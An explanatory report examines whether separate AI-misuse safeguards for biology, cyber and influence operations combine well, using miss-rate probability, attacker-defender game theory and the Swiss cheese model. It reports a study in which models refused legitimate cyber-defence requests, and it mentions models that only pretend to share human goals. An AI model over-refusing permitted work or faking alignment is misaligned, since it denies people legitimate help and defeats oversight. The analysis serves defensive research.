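# Do threat-specific defences against AI misuse add up or leave gaps between them?

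## How defences against AI misuse are divided by threat

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Most concern is about general-purpose models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, which write text and computer code, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Because one model can help with very different kinds of harm, companies and governments sort misuse into harm areas, the categories they use to test for it, guard against it and report it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, covers manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons in separate sections. Organisations divide misuse differently. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations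 the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, has seven harm areas, including surveillance, fraud and conventional weapons.

Most safeguards against AI misuse are threat-specific, meaning that people design, test and run them for a single kind of harm. For example, a filter for dangerous virology does not screen for ransomware, and the staff who vet biologists do not vet network engineers. Whether such defences add up is most in question for biological misuse, cyberattacks and influence operations, because these threats have so little in common.

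### The harm areas and their safeguards

Biological misuse means using AI to help produce or spread a disease-causing organism or a toxin. The main fear is that a model could supply expertise that an attacker lacks. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Concern has since shifted towards more skilled users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user abilities unavailable elsewhere.

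Developers guard against biological misuse inside the AI system in two main ways. Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that run alongside the model and check its inputs and outputs. When a classifier flags something on Fable 5, a less capable model handles the request instead. Outside the AI system, companies that make DNA to order can compare each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and verify the customer's identity before shipping. These checks work the same way whichever AI model the customer used, if any. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, treats society-level measures as a complement to technical safeguards against biological misuse.

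Biological foundation models learn from data such as DNA or protein sequences rather than conversation. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), they have no representation of a user's intent and cannot refuse a request. Preventing their misuse therefore depends mostly on controls on access, training data and use.

Cyber misuse is the use of AI to break into, spy on or damage computer systems. Anthropic's post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards describes classifiers that sort requests into four groups: prohibited (such as ransomware), high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, and benign (such as debugging or installing security updates). Dual use means useful to both attackers and defenders. Developers also use vetted access, which means they check who a customer is and give approved organisations a less restricted model. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026)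 announced a pilot of this kind for security work. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists separate vetting programmes for security teams and life scientists, a clear example of dividing defences by threat.

Outside the AI system, the main defence against cyberattacks is patching, which means repairing software flaws before attackers can use them. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Rescorla, in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026), puts more weight on such repairs than on guardrails, arguing that models anyone can download already have similar hacking abilities and run beyond any company's control.

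An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Safeguards inside the AI system have the least evidence of misuse to detect here. Rescorla points out that the prompts behind disinformation often look like any others, and the text or image may be unobjectionable until someone passes it off as true. A request for thirty cheerful comments about a new tram line reads the same whether it comes from a transport office or from someone who plans to post them under thirty invented names. Monitoring accounts suits the problem better than checking single requests, because staff can look for patterns across weeks of activity.

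Much of the remaining work falls to others. Social media platforms remove networks of fake accounts. Camera makers and publishers can attach provenance labels, which are cryptographic records of where a genuine photograph or video came from. Rescorla considers verifiable provenance the most practical answer to AI-generated disinformation, but concedes that the vast majority of devices do not yet add these labels and that messaging apps and social media sites often remove them.

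Defences against different kinds of AI misuse use the same basic tools. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, covers cyberattacks together with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It groups current practice into filtering of training data, later training of the model, monitoring, access control and evaluation before release. The list of things to look for, the people who write it and the threshold for raising an alarm differ between areas. Defences against two different threats may thus share software, training methods and staff, so they may also fail together.

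### Why companies build them separately

The obvious reason to divide defences by threat is that each threat requires different expertise. To narrow its biology classifier, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, described harmless uses in detail, got feedback from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained it on new examples. Only people who know laboratory work can judge such rules. The equivalent rules for cyber misuse require security engineers, and analysts of influence operations need to know the language and politics of the country involved.

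These specialists also follow different rules about secrecy. In computer security, Anthropic notes, the long-standing view is that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders learn what to fix. Biological weaknesses can't be fixed quickly across a whole population, so a detailed account of one can stay dangerous for years, and those who hold it have reason to share it with few people. Investigators of influence operations, however, often publish what they find, because exposing an operation helps counter it. A single team covering all these threats would need to decide, case by case, which members could read which files.

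Legitimate work resembles misuse in each area, but to different extents and in different ways. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and Anthropic also cites captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from components of snake venom. The overlap is larger in cybersecurity, where clients pay penetration testers to attack their systems. The testers do what a criminal hacker would do, and the only difference is that they have the client's permission.

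*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models refuse legitimate requests from cyber defenders. It examined 2,390 requests that student teams made while defending live computer systems in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a sanctioned contest against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, counting deflections and answers too vague to use as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means making a computer more difficult to break into, and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software, but none of the requests to analyse logs. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the students' authorisation, compared with 11.6% of the rest.

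The models in that study date from 2024, so its percentages are out of date, but the difficulty remains. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards on its Astra model might mistake legitimate activity for cyber misuse. The study's result on authorisation also helps to explain the appeal of vetted access. Anyone can claim authorisation in a prompt, but a vetting programme checks the claim separately.

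The harm done by false alarms also differs between biology, cyber misuse and influence operations, so a company that set one threshold for all three would get at least two of them wrong. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. In the company's tests, an update in August 2026 cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, though requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design are still diverted. Anthropic never meant to block all cyber requests, because a defender responding to an attack may need the help that a classifier withholds. Defences against influence operations may wrongly stop a campaigner with an unpopular opinion.

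The timing of new safeguards has reinforced the division. OpenAI strengthened its biology safeguards in June 2025, as its models approached the "High" level of biological capability in its safety framework, and later applied the same approach to cyber capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and the company significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions in response. Safety frameworks of this kind differ in the harms they cover and trigger new safeguards one capability at a time, so defences against different threats differ in age and in how much they have been tested.

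### Two meanings of "add up"

Security specialists rarely rely on a single safeguard. They use defence in depth, which means several layers of safeguards that an attempt must pass in turn, so that one can fail without harm following. The usual picture is a stack of Swiss cheese slices, in which each slice is a layer and each hole a weakness. Harm gets through only where the holes in every slice line up. Bengio and colleagues use this picture for AI and compare it with the way vaccines, masks and hand-washing together reduce infection, though none of them is perfect. Critics object to what the picture leaves out.

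When people say that defences add up, they may mean that the miss rates of layers against one threat multiply. A safeguard's miss rate is the share of harmful attempts it fails to stop. If two layers each have a miss rate of 10% and fail independently, only 1% of attempts will get past both. In general, the combined miss rate of independent layers is the product of their individual miss rates, m₁ × m₂ × … . If both layers miss exactly the same attempts, the combined rate stays at 10% and the second layer adds no protection. Two safeguards have correlated failures when they tend to miss the same attempts more often than they would if they failed independently.

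Few developers can yet supply these numbers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that everyone recommends layers but "nobody says what a layer is worth". *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues) describes existing evaluations as a "patchwork of evidence" that is difficult to connect to real decisions. It proposes that developers build a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The developer has testers try to defeat the safeguards, estimates how much effort that takes, and uses the estimate in a model of how much the AI system would help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun to estimate the risk that remains when several controls work together.

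"Add up" can also mean that defences against different threats together cover all the threats. In this sense, their failure probabilities should not be multiplied as they might be for layers against a single threat. A burglar must defeat both locks if they are on the same door, but only one if they are on separate doors. Similarly, a biology classifier does not stop ransomware, however good it is. A company could have excellent layers against every threat on its list and still leave out a serious harm. Some safeguards, such as account monitoring and identity checks, can work against several kinds of harm, so they are the most likely to both add a layer against individual threats and widen coverage across threats.

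### Where gaps can open

A coverage gap is a harm for which no safeguard or body is responsible. Such gaps can form at the boundaries between harm areas. Anthropic, for example, places fraud and scams outside its cyber classifiers unless they involve malicious software or some other cyber element. This exclusion would leave a gap only if no other safeguard or body were responsible for one of the excluded harms, and the company says separate classifiers block some of the activities on its out-of-scope list.

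A strength gap is a large difference in how well the same system guards against two harms, as when a library protects its books with an alarm gate but its laptops with only a paper sign-out sheet. Some unevenness is sensible, because a pandemic is worse than a batch of fake comments and deserves more effort. But attackers may respond to a stronger defence by switching to another target or method, which is called displacement. If this happens often, attacks that get through the weaker defence offset part of the benefit of the stronger one. Uneven defences may simply reflect good priorities if displacement is rare.

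In a connection gap, different defenders see parts of an activity but none of them sees the whole. Suppose a bank's computer-security team notices that a customer has logged in from a new phone, while its fraud team notices an unusually large transfer from the same account. Neither event is alarming alone, and the two teams do not talk, so nobody rings the customer. The corresponding worry in AI misuse is a compound operation, which combines activity from two or more harm areas towards a single aim. Better classifiers may not help, since each part can fall below the level at which any specialist would act. Making someone new responsible for each part would not help either, because each part already has someone responsible for it.

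### What the evidence can show

Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on AI risks as uneven, with solid data on some harms and only laboratory studies, modelling or theory on others. The evidence on gaps between defences is even more mixed. Theory can establish what follows if layers fail independently, but not whether they do. Experiments on AI safeguards can measure that directly, though only for particular models and test requests, and the models soon go out of date. Audits of safety frameworks and laws show which harms someone has undertaken to guard against, but very little about how well. Misuse cases from AI companies are real, but they include only what a company noticed and chose to publish. Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse", so they cannot be used to estimate how common misuse is. Past attacks show what is possible but not how often it will happen, and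 exercises test officials only against an invented scenario. Studies of attackers who switch targets record actual behaviour, but applying their results to AI means assuming that people who misuse it respond to obstacles in a similar way. Evaluations of security programmes come closest to the practical choice between separate and joint teams, but organisations with joint teams usually also differ in budget, size and leadership, which makes the effect of joining teams hard to separate from the rest.

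## What probability and game theory say about adding defences

Two layers that guard against the same threat are the simplest case. If their miss rates are p₁ and p₂, the share of attempts that gets past both of them is exactly

p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁p₂ is the rate at which both layers would miss an attempt if they failed independently, and the rest of the formula corrects it for correlated failure. The symbol φ (phi) is the correlation between the two layers' misses. To find it, testers can send the same attempts through both layers, record 1 for a miss and 0 for a stop, and calculate the ordinary correlation between the two columns. φ is 0 if the layers fail independently, positive if they tend to miss the same attempts and negative if they tend to miss different ones.

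Suppose again that both layers miss 10% of attempts. The square root is then 0.09, so the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09φ, which ranges from 1% when φ is 0 to 10% when φ is 1. At φ = 0.43 the rate is about 4.9%, nearly five times the 1% found by multiplying the two miss rates. At that value, the second layer stops only about half of the attempts that the first layer misses, even though it stops 90% of attempts overall.

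Halving the misses is still worthwhile. Correlation between layers reduces the benefit of adding a second one but doesn't cancel it. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply the formula to language models and point out that a second layer helps whenever it stops anything the first one missed.

They also give two reasons to use the formula with care. First, it assumes that both layers judge the same input, but real systems often run their layers in sequence, and a layer that rewrites a request changes what the next one receives. Second, φ can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. If one layer misses 10% of attempts and another misses 40%, the worst case is that the second misses everything the first misses, which makes it useless as a backup, yet φ is then only about 0.41. A correlation that halves the benefit of one pair of layers can eliminate the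 benefit of another, so a value of φ means little without the miss rates. Researchers have only recently begun to measure φ for AI safeguards.

### Why separately built defences fail together

Some correlated failures have an obvious common cause. Two burglar alarms on one fuse both stop working when the fuse blows. AI safeguards can share a supplier, a set of training examples or a list of approved customers, and an error in any of these can make several layers fail at once. The joint miss rate can't fall below the rate of such shared failures. If a shared fault disables every layer in 2% of attempts, at least 2% of attempts will get through, however many layers the developer adds.

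Developers could try to avoid common causes of failure by giving each layer to a different team with different tools. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this would not make the layers independent. They were writing for NASA about critical software such as flight control. For such software, several teams can write the same program separately, in the hope that the versions will fail independently, and the system takes a majority vote on their outputs.

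Eckhardt and Lee's argument turns on the fact that some inputs are more difficult than others. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programs that teams might have written that would fail on it. Two programs picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is

(average of θ)² + (variance of θ)

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would equal the squared average. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. Programs can therefore fail together more often than independence would predict, even if they were written separately.

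They illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. This happens because a tail on one coin is weak evidence that the condition favours tails, even though neither coin affects the other.

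The effect can be much larger than one percentage point. In an invented example, nine in ten harmful requests are easy to recognise, and each of two filters misses 1 in 30 of them. The other tenth are difficult, and each filter misses 70% of them. Each filter has an overall miss rate of 10%, and on any given request the two fail independently. Both miss 0.9 × (1/30)² + 0.1 × 0.7² of all requests, which is 5%. That is about the same as in the example with φ = 0.43, although these filters share no code, data or staff. Nearly all the requests that get through are difficult ones. A third filter of the same kind would lower the joint miss rate to about 3.4%, compared with 0.1% if the three filters' failures were independent across all requests.

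Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many programs a critical system might need to keep its overall failure rate below one in a billion. They assumed that a single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average, and that about 1% of inputs account for all of these failures. Under these assumptions, the system would need 17 programs, while the usual calculation, which treats failures as independent, gives five. They had no data on how failures are actually spread across inputs, so the figure of 17 is only an illustration.

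Defences built with deliberately different methods can do better. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, describe a later extension of the model in which teams have to use different methods, so that what is difficult for one may be easy for another. A covariance then replaces the variance in the formula. It measures whether the same inputs are difficult for both methods, and it can be negative. For example, one filter might miss 18% of one kind of request and 2% of another, equally common kind, while a second filter does the reverse. Each would miss 10% overall, but together they would miss only 0.36%, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. Popov and Littlewood think a negative covariance unlikely in practice. They also warn that some kinds of testing make programs more reliable but also more alike. The same could happen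 to two AI filters if developers keep correcting them against the same test requests.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) treat shared failures as the main question about defence in depth for AI. They write about alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, and begin by comparing independent failures with perfectly correlated ones. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten will fail together 10% of the time, which is worse than relying on one technique with a 1% failure rate.

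They then examine which of seven conditions could defeat each of seven alignment techniques. The conditions include a sudden jump in AI capabilities and the early emergence of models that only pretend to share human goals. Three techniques that are easy to adopt share nearly all their weaknesses, largely because they all fit into the same standard training process. If this holds more widely, the layers that are easiest to add may provide the least extra protection.

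Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often favour techniques that fail in unusual conditions, even over more dependable ones. The joint-miss formula shows how a less dependable layer can reduce misses more. If a developer's existing layer misses 10% of attempts, adding a second that also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.43 between their misses, gives a joint miss rate of 4.9%. Adding one that misses 30% but fails independently of the first gives 3%.

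The arithmetic applies equally to safeguards against misuse, but Dung and Mai's findings about particular techniques do not. They call their analysis exploratory, and they reasoned about each technique without running experiments of their own. They also left out monitoring and governance controls, which defences against misuse rely on heavily.

### Operations that need every step, and attackers who need any one

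The miss rates of defences against different threats can also multiply, but only for an attacker who has to get past several of those defences. In an invented example, a company's defences miss 2% of biological misuse, 30% of cyber misuse and 60% of influence operations.

If biological defences miss 2% of attempts, cyber defences miss 30%, and the two fail independently, a compound operation that needs both a biological and a cyber step will get through 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.6% of the time. Halving either miss rate, to 1% for biological or 15% for cyber, halves the total to 0.3%. If the cyber improvement were cheaper, spending on cyber defence would be the best way to reduce this biological danger.

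This calculation could understate the share of operations that gets through, for two reasons. First, attackers differ in skill, just as requests differ in difficulty. Suppose that a tenth of groups are skilled and get past the biological defence 11% of the time and the cyber defence 75% of the time, while the rest manage 1% and 25%. The averages are still 2% and 30%, but the share of operations that gets through rises from 0.6% to about 1%. Second, attackers might be able to complete one of the steps elsewhere. Rescorla points out that anyone can download models with similar hacking abilities. If a group can complete the cyber step without the company's model, the company's cyber defence no longer helps, and the share that gets through returns to 2%, the rate for the biological defence alone.

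Many attackers need only one success of any kind. Arce, Kovenock and Roberson (2012), in *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies*, quote the IRA's statement after its Brighton hotel bomb failed to kill Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister: "We only have to be lucky once." An attacker who would accept any of the three harms but can try only one will choose an influence operation and succeed 60% of the time. Halving the biological miss rate doesn't change that. If the attacker tries each harm once, halving that rate lowers the chance of at least one success only from 72.6% to 72.3%.

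One objection is that the harms differ enormously in size, and few people who want one of them would settle for another. The model in Bier (2005), *Choosing What to Protect*, a report for a US centre that studies terrorism risk, can account for this. The attacker multiplies the value they place on each target by the chance of success and picks the target with the highest result. The attacker's values may differ from the defender's, and the defender does not know them. Bier notes that the "targets" can also be different kinds of attack on one place, such as nuclear and biological attacks on a city.

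Here is the same example with invented values for an attacker who cares most about biological harm:

| Harm | Value to the attacker | Miss rate | Value × miss rate | After halving the biological miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100 | 2% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Cyber | 5 | 30% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Influence | 1 | 60% | 0.6 | 0.6 |

This attacker starts with the best-defended harm. When the biological defence improves, the attacker switches to a cyberattack and expects to gain 1.5 instead of 2. The improvement therefore does some good, but it cuts the attacker's expected gain by less than half, and any further improvement to the biological defence would have no effect on this attacker. If society put the damage from a biological attack at 1,000 and from a cyberattack at 5, the expected damage would fall from 20 to 1.5. Pushing an attacker from a catastrophic harm to a lesser one is a success.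 Bier similarly observes that occasional small or moderate terrorist attacks can be a sign that the defence is working.

So the objection is a good argument for accepting uneven defences when the stronger ones guard against greater harms. It applies less well when defenders have strengthened the wrong thing. In Bier's model, a target can be "too secure", because hardening a less valuable target can push attackers towards one whose loss would be worse. Terrorists who can no longer use their preferred method may turn to one that is more costly or difficult for them but kills more people.

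Bier also considers attackers who have other uses for their time and money, and who attack only if the best option on the list is worth more to them. In the table, an attacker who needs an expected gain of at least 1.6 would attack at first but give up once the biological miss rate had halved. A stronger biological defence can therefore deter such an attacker altogether, even though the cyber and influence defences are as weak as before.

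Some attackers would never switch, such as a ransomware gang that wants money and has no use for a pathogen. If every attacker were like this, the total expected damage would be the sum, over all harms, of the number of attempts times the miss rate times the damage from a success. Improving the defence against one harm would reduce that harm's part of the sum and leave the rest unchanged. The weakest defence decides the outcome only for attackers who are willing to switch, and research on displacement gives some idea of how common they are.

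Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, analyse a game that combines layers with multiple targets. The defender must protect every network, while the attacker gains by taking any one. Some networks contain backups, all of which the attacker must defeat to take the network. The defender does worse as a quantity we can call exposure rises. A target without a backup adds 1 to exposure, and a network with k backups adds 1/k.

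On this measure, three harms with one layer of defence each give an exposure of 3. Putting ten layers on the biological defence alone lowers it to 2.1, because the other two harms still contribute 1 each. Putting two layers on each harm lowers it to 1.5, so three extra layers spread across the threats reduce exposure more than nine extra layers on one of them. However, the game treats the loss of any network as a total loss, so the result is a poor guide where one harm is far worse than the others. It also assumes that the attacker must beat each backup separately, which rules out a single fault that disables them all.

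The attacker in this game strikes at most one network and chooses it unpredictably. Every network has some chance of being chosen, so even a strong defence doesn't rule out an attack on that network. Adding more targets also makes the defender worse off. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, found that a defender who must hold every front gains nothing from the contest if there are enough fronts, even with an advantage on each of them.

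### Who sets the level of protection

Different organisations often control different parts of a defence, so the level of protection depends partly on what each is willing to spend. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated the problem with a circular island whose inhabitants each build a section of the dike around it. The sea comes in over the lowest section, so whoever builds that section determines how safe everyone is.

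Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the idea to computer security and compares three cases. Reliability may depend on the total effort of all parties, on the highest effort by any one party, or on the lowest, which is the weakest-link case. With a weakest link, each party raises its effort until a little more protection is no longer worth the cost to itself. The party with the least to gain relative to its costs stops first, and this sets the reliability of the whole system. The others have no reason to go further, because their extra effort would not make the system more reliable. If parties differ in their costs, a larger group is also likely to be less reliable, because it is more likely to include someone for whom protection is very expensive.

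The weakest-link model fits some defences against a single threat. If a customer whom one DNA supplier rejects can order from another, the least careful supplier sets the level of protection for all of them. The model fits defences against different threats less well. A weak defence against influence operations lowers the protection against biological misuse only if it helps people carry out biological misuse. Otherwise, it matters to the biology team only because attackers the team blocks might switch to influence operations.

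One advantage of weakest links is that people are less tempted to leave the work to others. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found that free riding was least common when the lowest contribution decided the outcome and most common when the highest did. Someone who knows that nobody else can make up for a gap has a reason to fill it. A harder problem is a party that gains too little from protection to contribute. Varian finds that making parties liable for any failure does not generally solve this, but a required standard of care can if those who fall below it have to pay for the damage to the others.

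Separate defenders can also spend too much. In a version of Bier's model, two defenders each protect one target and count only their own losses. Each gains by pushing the attacker towards the other, so together they spend more on defence than it is worth to them. Bier suggests that when the US Postal Service made its mail more secure, it may have shifted some of the risk onto private carriers such as Federal Express. The same can happen within one government if each agency considers only its own area. The head of a company's biology safeguards would have a similar incentive if managers judged the job only by the number of biological incidents.

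*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) presents the underlying model, in which the defender does better by allocating resources centrally. This advantage depends on attackers who switch targets, because otherwise separate defenders have no risk to pass on to each other. Some protection instead lowers the risk to others. Bier's example is computer security that stops a virus from spreading. Because it also protects other people, those who pay for it are likely to buy too little.

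Another option is to spend on measures that protect everything at once. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) includes border defence, intelligence and counterterrorist operations because success in any of these protects every site. For AI misuse, the closest equivalents are account monitoring and identity checks. If such a measure stopped a fifth of what each specialised defence misses, the attacker in the invented example who is content with any harm would succeed 48% of the time instead of 60%. Halving the biological miss rate left that attacker's success rate at 60%.

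### What separate monitoring loses

The miss rates so far are averages over many kinds of attempts, but an intelligent attacker will look for the kind that works. In the two-filter example, an attacker who learned to send only the difficult requests would get past both filters 49% of the time, although the average joint miss rate is 5%. Persistence also helps the attacker. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, someone who makes 50 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

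But probing leaves traces, and a defender who notices them can close the account long before the fiftieth attempt. The attacker's chance of success therefore depends heavily on whether anyone sees the traces together.

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is one attacker for every 1,000 legitimate customers. A biology team watches for a sign that attackers are 40 times as likely to show as legitimate customers are. A cyber team watches for a different sign with the same ratio. Assume for now that the two signs are independent, both among attackers and among legitimate customers.

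Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, each sign multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 1,000 by 40. Either sign alone raises the odds to 40 to 1,000, a probability of about 4%, and neither team would close an account at that level. Both signs together raise the odds to 1,600 to 1,000, or about 62%. If the teams do not share their findings, they may both dismiss an account that is more likely than not to belong to an attacker.

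If there are 1,000 attackers and a million legitimate customers, and each sign appears in 40% of attackers and 1% of legitimate customers, then each team has a list of 10,400 suspicious accounts, of which 400 belong to attackers. Only 260 accounts are on both lists, and 160 of those belong to attackers. Investigators could check 260 accounts one by one, but probably not 10,400. Neither team has to improve its classifier to produce the shorter list.

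The shorter list leaves out 840 of the 1,000 attackers, so it can only supplement each team's own alarms. It works best on compound operations, because the people who carry them out are the most likely to show signs in more than one harm area.

The benefit also shrinks if the signs are related. For example, a legitimate company that protects laboratories from hackers might well show both. If attackers who showed the first sign were only five times as likely to show the second as legitimate customers who showed the first, the probability that a customer with both signs is an attacker would be about 17% instead of 62%. Even two independent signs would leave that probability at about 0.16% if there were only one attacker for every million legitimate customers.

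A company could pool evidence without merging its teams by having each team send its suspicions to a shared system. The teams would have to pass on suspicions that are too weak to act on alone. In this example, about 25 of every 26 customers they reported would be innocent.

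## What the Swiss cheese model leaves out

The Swiss cheese model, which illustrates defence in depth as a stack of slices, comes from the study of accidents. James Reason, the British psychologist who developed it, started with much smaller mistakes. One afternoon in the early 1970s, he was making tea and feeding a hungry cat when he put a spoonful of cat food in the teapot. He noticed that the slip wasn't random, because the two tasks were similar and he was doing both at once. He began to record such errors.

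*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces how this interest grew into a theory of disasters. Accidents such as those at Bhopal and Chernobyl in the 1980s made it clear that operators' mistakes were only a small part of the explanation. In 1988 Reason compared the deeper causes to "resident pathogens", weaknesses that an organisation carries until they combine with something else to cause an accident. He argued that managers can look for these weaknesses in advance, whereas they can rarely predict an operator's mistake.

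The drawing dates from 1987, when Reason was in a pub with John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, who sketched a row of overlapping planes on a napkin. Reason added the holes. In the version he published in 1990, only the last of the five planes stood for an organisation's defences. The other four stood for its senior decision-makers, its line managers, the conditions people work in and the work itself.

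Reason distinguished active failures from latent conditions. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug commits an active failure. Storing two similarly packaged drugs on the same shelf is a latent condition, which may do no harm for months. Reason at first called latent conditions "latent errors", but changed the term on Wreathall's advice because a decision can weaken a system without being a mistake.

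Reason kept redrawing the model through the 1990s. In a 1993 version, he added an arrow from management directly to the defences, because he had concluded from reports on accidents such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger that a disaster could happen without any active failure. The Swiss cheese version appeared in 2000, in an article for the *British Medical Journal*. Many of the journal's readers knew little about the field, so Reason simplified the drawing, using an analogy suggested by Rob Lee, who had headed Australia's air-safety investigation bureau. Every slice was now a barrier, with holes that open, close and move. The drawing no longer separated active failures from latent conditions, though the article's text still did.

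Reason wanted to explain accidents in organisations and to move attention from the person who made the last mistake to the decisions that made it likely. But in 1997 he wrote that investigators might have gone too far in looking for causes remote from the accident itself.

### Criticisms and replies

One complaint is that the model doesn't specify what the holes are or why they line up. An investigator applying it to a real hospital has no rules for deciding what counts as a slice. Reason agreed that no experiment could refute the model, but said he had never meant it to be scientific in that sense and cared more about its practical use. One speaker on The Safety of Work, a podcast by two safety researchers, called this the worst excuse an academic could give for their own model.

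The complaint applies less to the earlier versions, which show where in an organisation weaknesses arise. Reason also worked on a project for the oil company Shell that used a list of general failure types as warning signs. Larouzee and Le Coze defend the simplicity of the later drawing because it lets people with different expertise discuss safety together. But that works only if those people interpret the drawing in roughly the same way.

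Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, tested whether they do. He handed out a questionnaire at a healthcare quality conference and posted it online. It showed the drawing from 2000 with the labels hidden and asked what the slices, holes and arrow stood for, where an active error would appear, and how to make the system safer. Of the 159 people who gave usable answers, 85 said they knew the model very well or quite well, and Perneger analysed only their answers.

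He scored their answers to 23 statements, 11 of which fitted his own reading of the model. On average they judged 15.3 correctly, compared with 11.5 expected from guessing and 12 from ticking nothing. Only 31% recognised an active error as one of the holes, and only 48% read the arrow as the path from a hazard to a patient's injury. While 89% saw that plugging a hole would make the system safer, only 32% said the same of adding a slice, which is what AI developers mainly use the picture to illustrate.

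The respondents were volunteers, probably more interested in safety than most of their colleagues, and nobody had checked the questionnaire's reliability. Larouzee and Le Coze reply that people can be expected to read such a flexible picture differently. That is a fair defence when the drawing is used to start a discussion, but a weaker one when a company relies on the drawing to estimate how much protection another layer will provide.

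Other critics object that the model treats layers as separate when they interact. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, says it assumes that the barriers are independent, and calls it a new version of the 1930s domino model of accidents. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, classifies it as a linear model, in which causes combine along a path and prevention means strengthening the barriers. He prefers models in which causes and effects act on one another.

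The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984, before the Swiss cheese model existed, that in some technologies small failures interact in ways nobody can foresee and spread too fast for anyone to stop. He argued that adding backups makes this worse because it makes the system more complex. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy* gives the example of the Fermi nuclear reactor, where an emergency safety device broke off and blocked the flow of coolant.

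Reason partly agreed with Perrow. In 1988 he hypothesised that a more complex system can hold more pathogens, but also that a simple system with poor defences is more vulnerable than a complex one with good defences. He disagreed with Leveson and Hollnagel, and continued to regard his model as systemic. Latent conditions support his view because they can make layers fail together. For instance, a cut in the training budget can open holes in several slices at once.

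Larouzee and Le Coze conclude that critics have attacked only the 2000 drawing and ignored the earlier versions. They are sympathetic to Reason, though they acknowledge that he and Wreathall ran a consulting business and that some of his critics may have had commercial motives too. Their verdict seems right on independence, because the earlier versions connect the layers through management and the 2000 drawing does not. It is less convincing on other points. Reason himself said the model was untestable, and adding arrows does not make it testable.

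No version of the model explains how a defence wears away over time. Safeguard's *pure reason*, an assessment of Reason's legacy, recalls that he once drew a mouse nibbling at one of the layers, but argues that the model remained a static picture.

### The version that AI researchers use

AI safety usually uses the simplified version of the model, in which each safeguard is a slice. In January, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used the phrase "Swiss cheese model of defence in depth" and suggested that several independent, overlapping layers may be advisable. It warned that such methods were unlikely to be enough on their own. In November, the report's second key update (2025) described developers as adopting defence in depth, with safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring.

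Bengio and colleagues are more confident in the 2026 edition. Beside a drawing of the slices, they write that current techniques have flaws but that layering them "can offer much stronger protection against risks". Their layers include safeguards on the model as well as organisational and societal measures, such as controls on laboratory materials. They still expect defence in depth to be less effective against systemic risks (broad effects on society) than against accidents, malfunctions and malicious use.

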